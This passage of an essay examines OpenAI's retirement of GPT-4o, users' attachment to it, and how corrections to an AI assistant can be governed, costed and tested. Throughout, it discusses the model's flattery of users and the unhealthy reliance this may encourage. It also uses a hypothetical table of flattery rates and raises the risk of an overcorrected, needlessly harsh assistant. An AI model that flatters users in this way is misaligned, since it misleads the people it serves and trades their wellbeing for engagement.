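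OpenAI had named the replacement, GPT‑5.1, as one of the models that user feedback had shaped, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT‑5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT‑4o. Developers could still use some versions of GPT‑4o in their own software, and OpenAI's community forum lists 14 January 2027 as the end date for that service.

In October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT‑4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports his complaint that the company retired the model as obsolete but considered it too valuable to release. That is a fair complaint about commercial secrecy, but if GPT‑4o's warmth did encourage unhealthy reliance, OpenAI would be unable to correct the published copies.

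### When attachment should count

According to VentureBeat, one critic saw the campaign as evidence against GPT‑4o, arguing that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. This could be true, but the campaign alone does not show it, because patients would object to losing a very good doctor as well as one who prescribed whatever they asked for.

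Users' attachment to a model should nearly always affect how a company changes it. Losing a companion or a working method is a real loss, even if the change is right. Lai suggests archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which organisations can turn on some older models. People who relied on a model every night have at least as good a claim to a transition period as those organisations do.

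Whether to make the change at all is a separate question, and answering it requires evidence other than users' attachment to the model. If a randomized trial found that people who kept the model were less lonely than similar people who lost it, their attachment would be a reason to keep it. If they were lonelier, their attachment would be a reason to make the change sooner and give them more support. Without such evidence, reviewers can ask whether users would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it, the test that distinguished Bob's case from Diana's. Users might stop liking the model's praise, but they would probably still like its jokes.

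A company may also be able to keep what people valued and remove the fault, since a system can be warm and still tell the novelist that his chapters are dull. OpenAI's warmth settings are an attempt at this, but many users still found the successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests such complaints by comparing the psychological safety of successive GPT models, and concludes that empathy did not change. A company should make such a comparison before telling users they are mistaken.

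### Who may order a change, and what it costs

In the off-switch game, one well-informed person holds the switch, but the assistant has engineers, managers, reviewers, regulators and 10 million users, who will disagree. Who can make a change should depend on how easy it is to reverse. A tester or an engineer on duty should be able to pause an update or restore last month's version, because a mistake would cause a delay of a day or two. A new reward affects everyone and may be hard to undo, so it should require the agreement of independent reviewers and a published reason. Regulators can order corrections where the law gives them that power.

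Publishing the reason for a change protects against bad corrections, such as an order to favour the owner's politics. A system that accepts every change from its owner would accept that order. Users should be able to choose their assistant's tone and object to a change, but they should not have a veto, because people who like a fault could then keep it in place for everyone else.

Obeying a review can cost a company money. GPT‑4o had been good for business. Wu cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced it. Suppose each of the imagined assistant's users pays £10 a month, and 1% leave because the corrected version flatters them less. The company loses

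100,000 × £10 × 12 = £12 million a year.

If the correction also reversed the hypothetical 0.02-point fall in life satisfaction, the public would gain £2.6 billion at the Treasury's valuation. None of that gain would appear in the company's accounts, so a company that weighed only its own costs would leave the fault uncorrected.

A company may lose fewer customers than a protest suggests. Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service, though the study would have missed people who left without posting. A rule that applied to every company would reduce the loss further, because customers could not find the same flattery elsewhere.

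### Testing that the correction worked

As with any review, the company should write down beforehand what it expects to improve, by how much, and what should stay the same. It should then test the old and new weights both with users' real memories and with none. Suppose these are the shares of test replies that flatter the user:

| | With a year of notes | With empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 30% |
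| New weights | 25% | 5% |

In a test with empty memory, retraining would appear to have removed most of the problem. But users with a year of notes would still get flattery in a quarter of replies, so the company would also have to correct the notes.

The tests should also check for new faults that replace the old one, like those that followed filtering in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. An assistant made less agreeable might become needlessly harsh or avoid giving opinions at all.

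Making a correction for some users before others would show whether it left people better off, as it would for a new feature. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT‑4o from a random half of its remaining users in February and from the rest in May, and surveyed both groups in between. The May group would also have had more notice. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, it reported how many people used the model, but not how losing it in August had affected them.

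Outsiders need a saved copy of the old version to check the company's claims. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT‑4o that ChatGPT users knew. The most recent fixed version is from November 2024, before the flattering update, its reversal and most of the period in which people became attached to the model. A company could give reviewers secure access to every major version it withdraws, without making those versions public again or releasing their weights.
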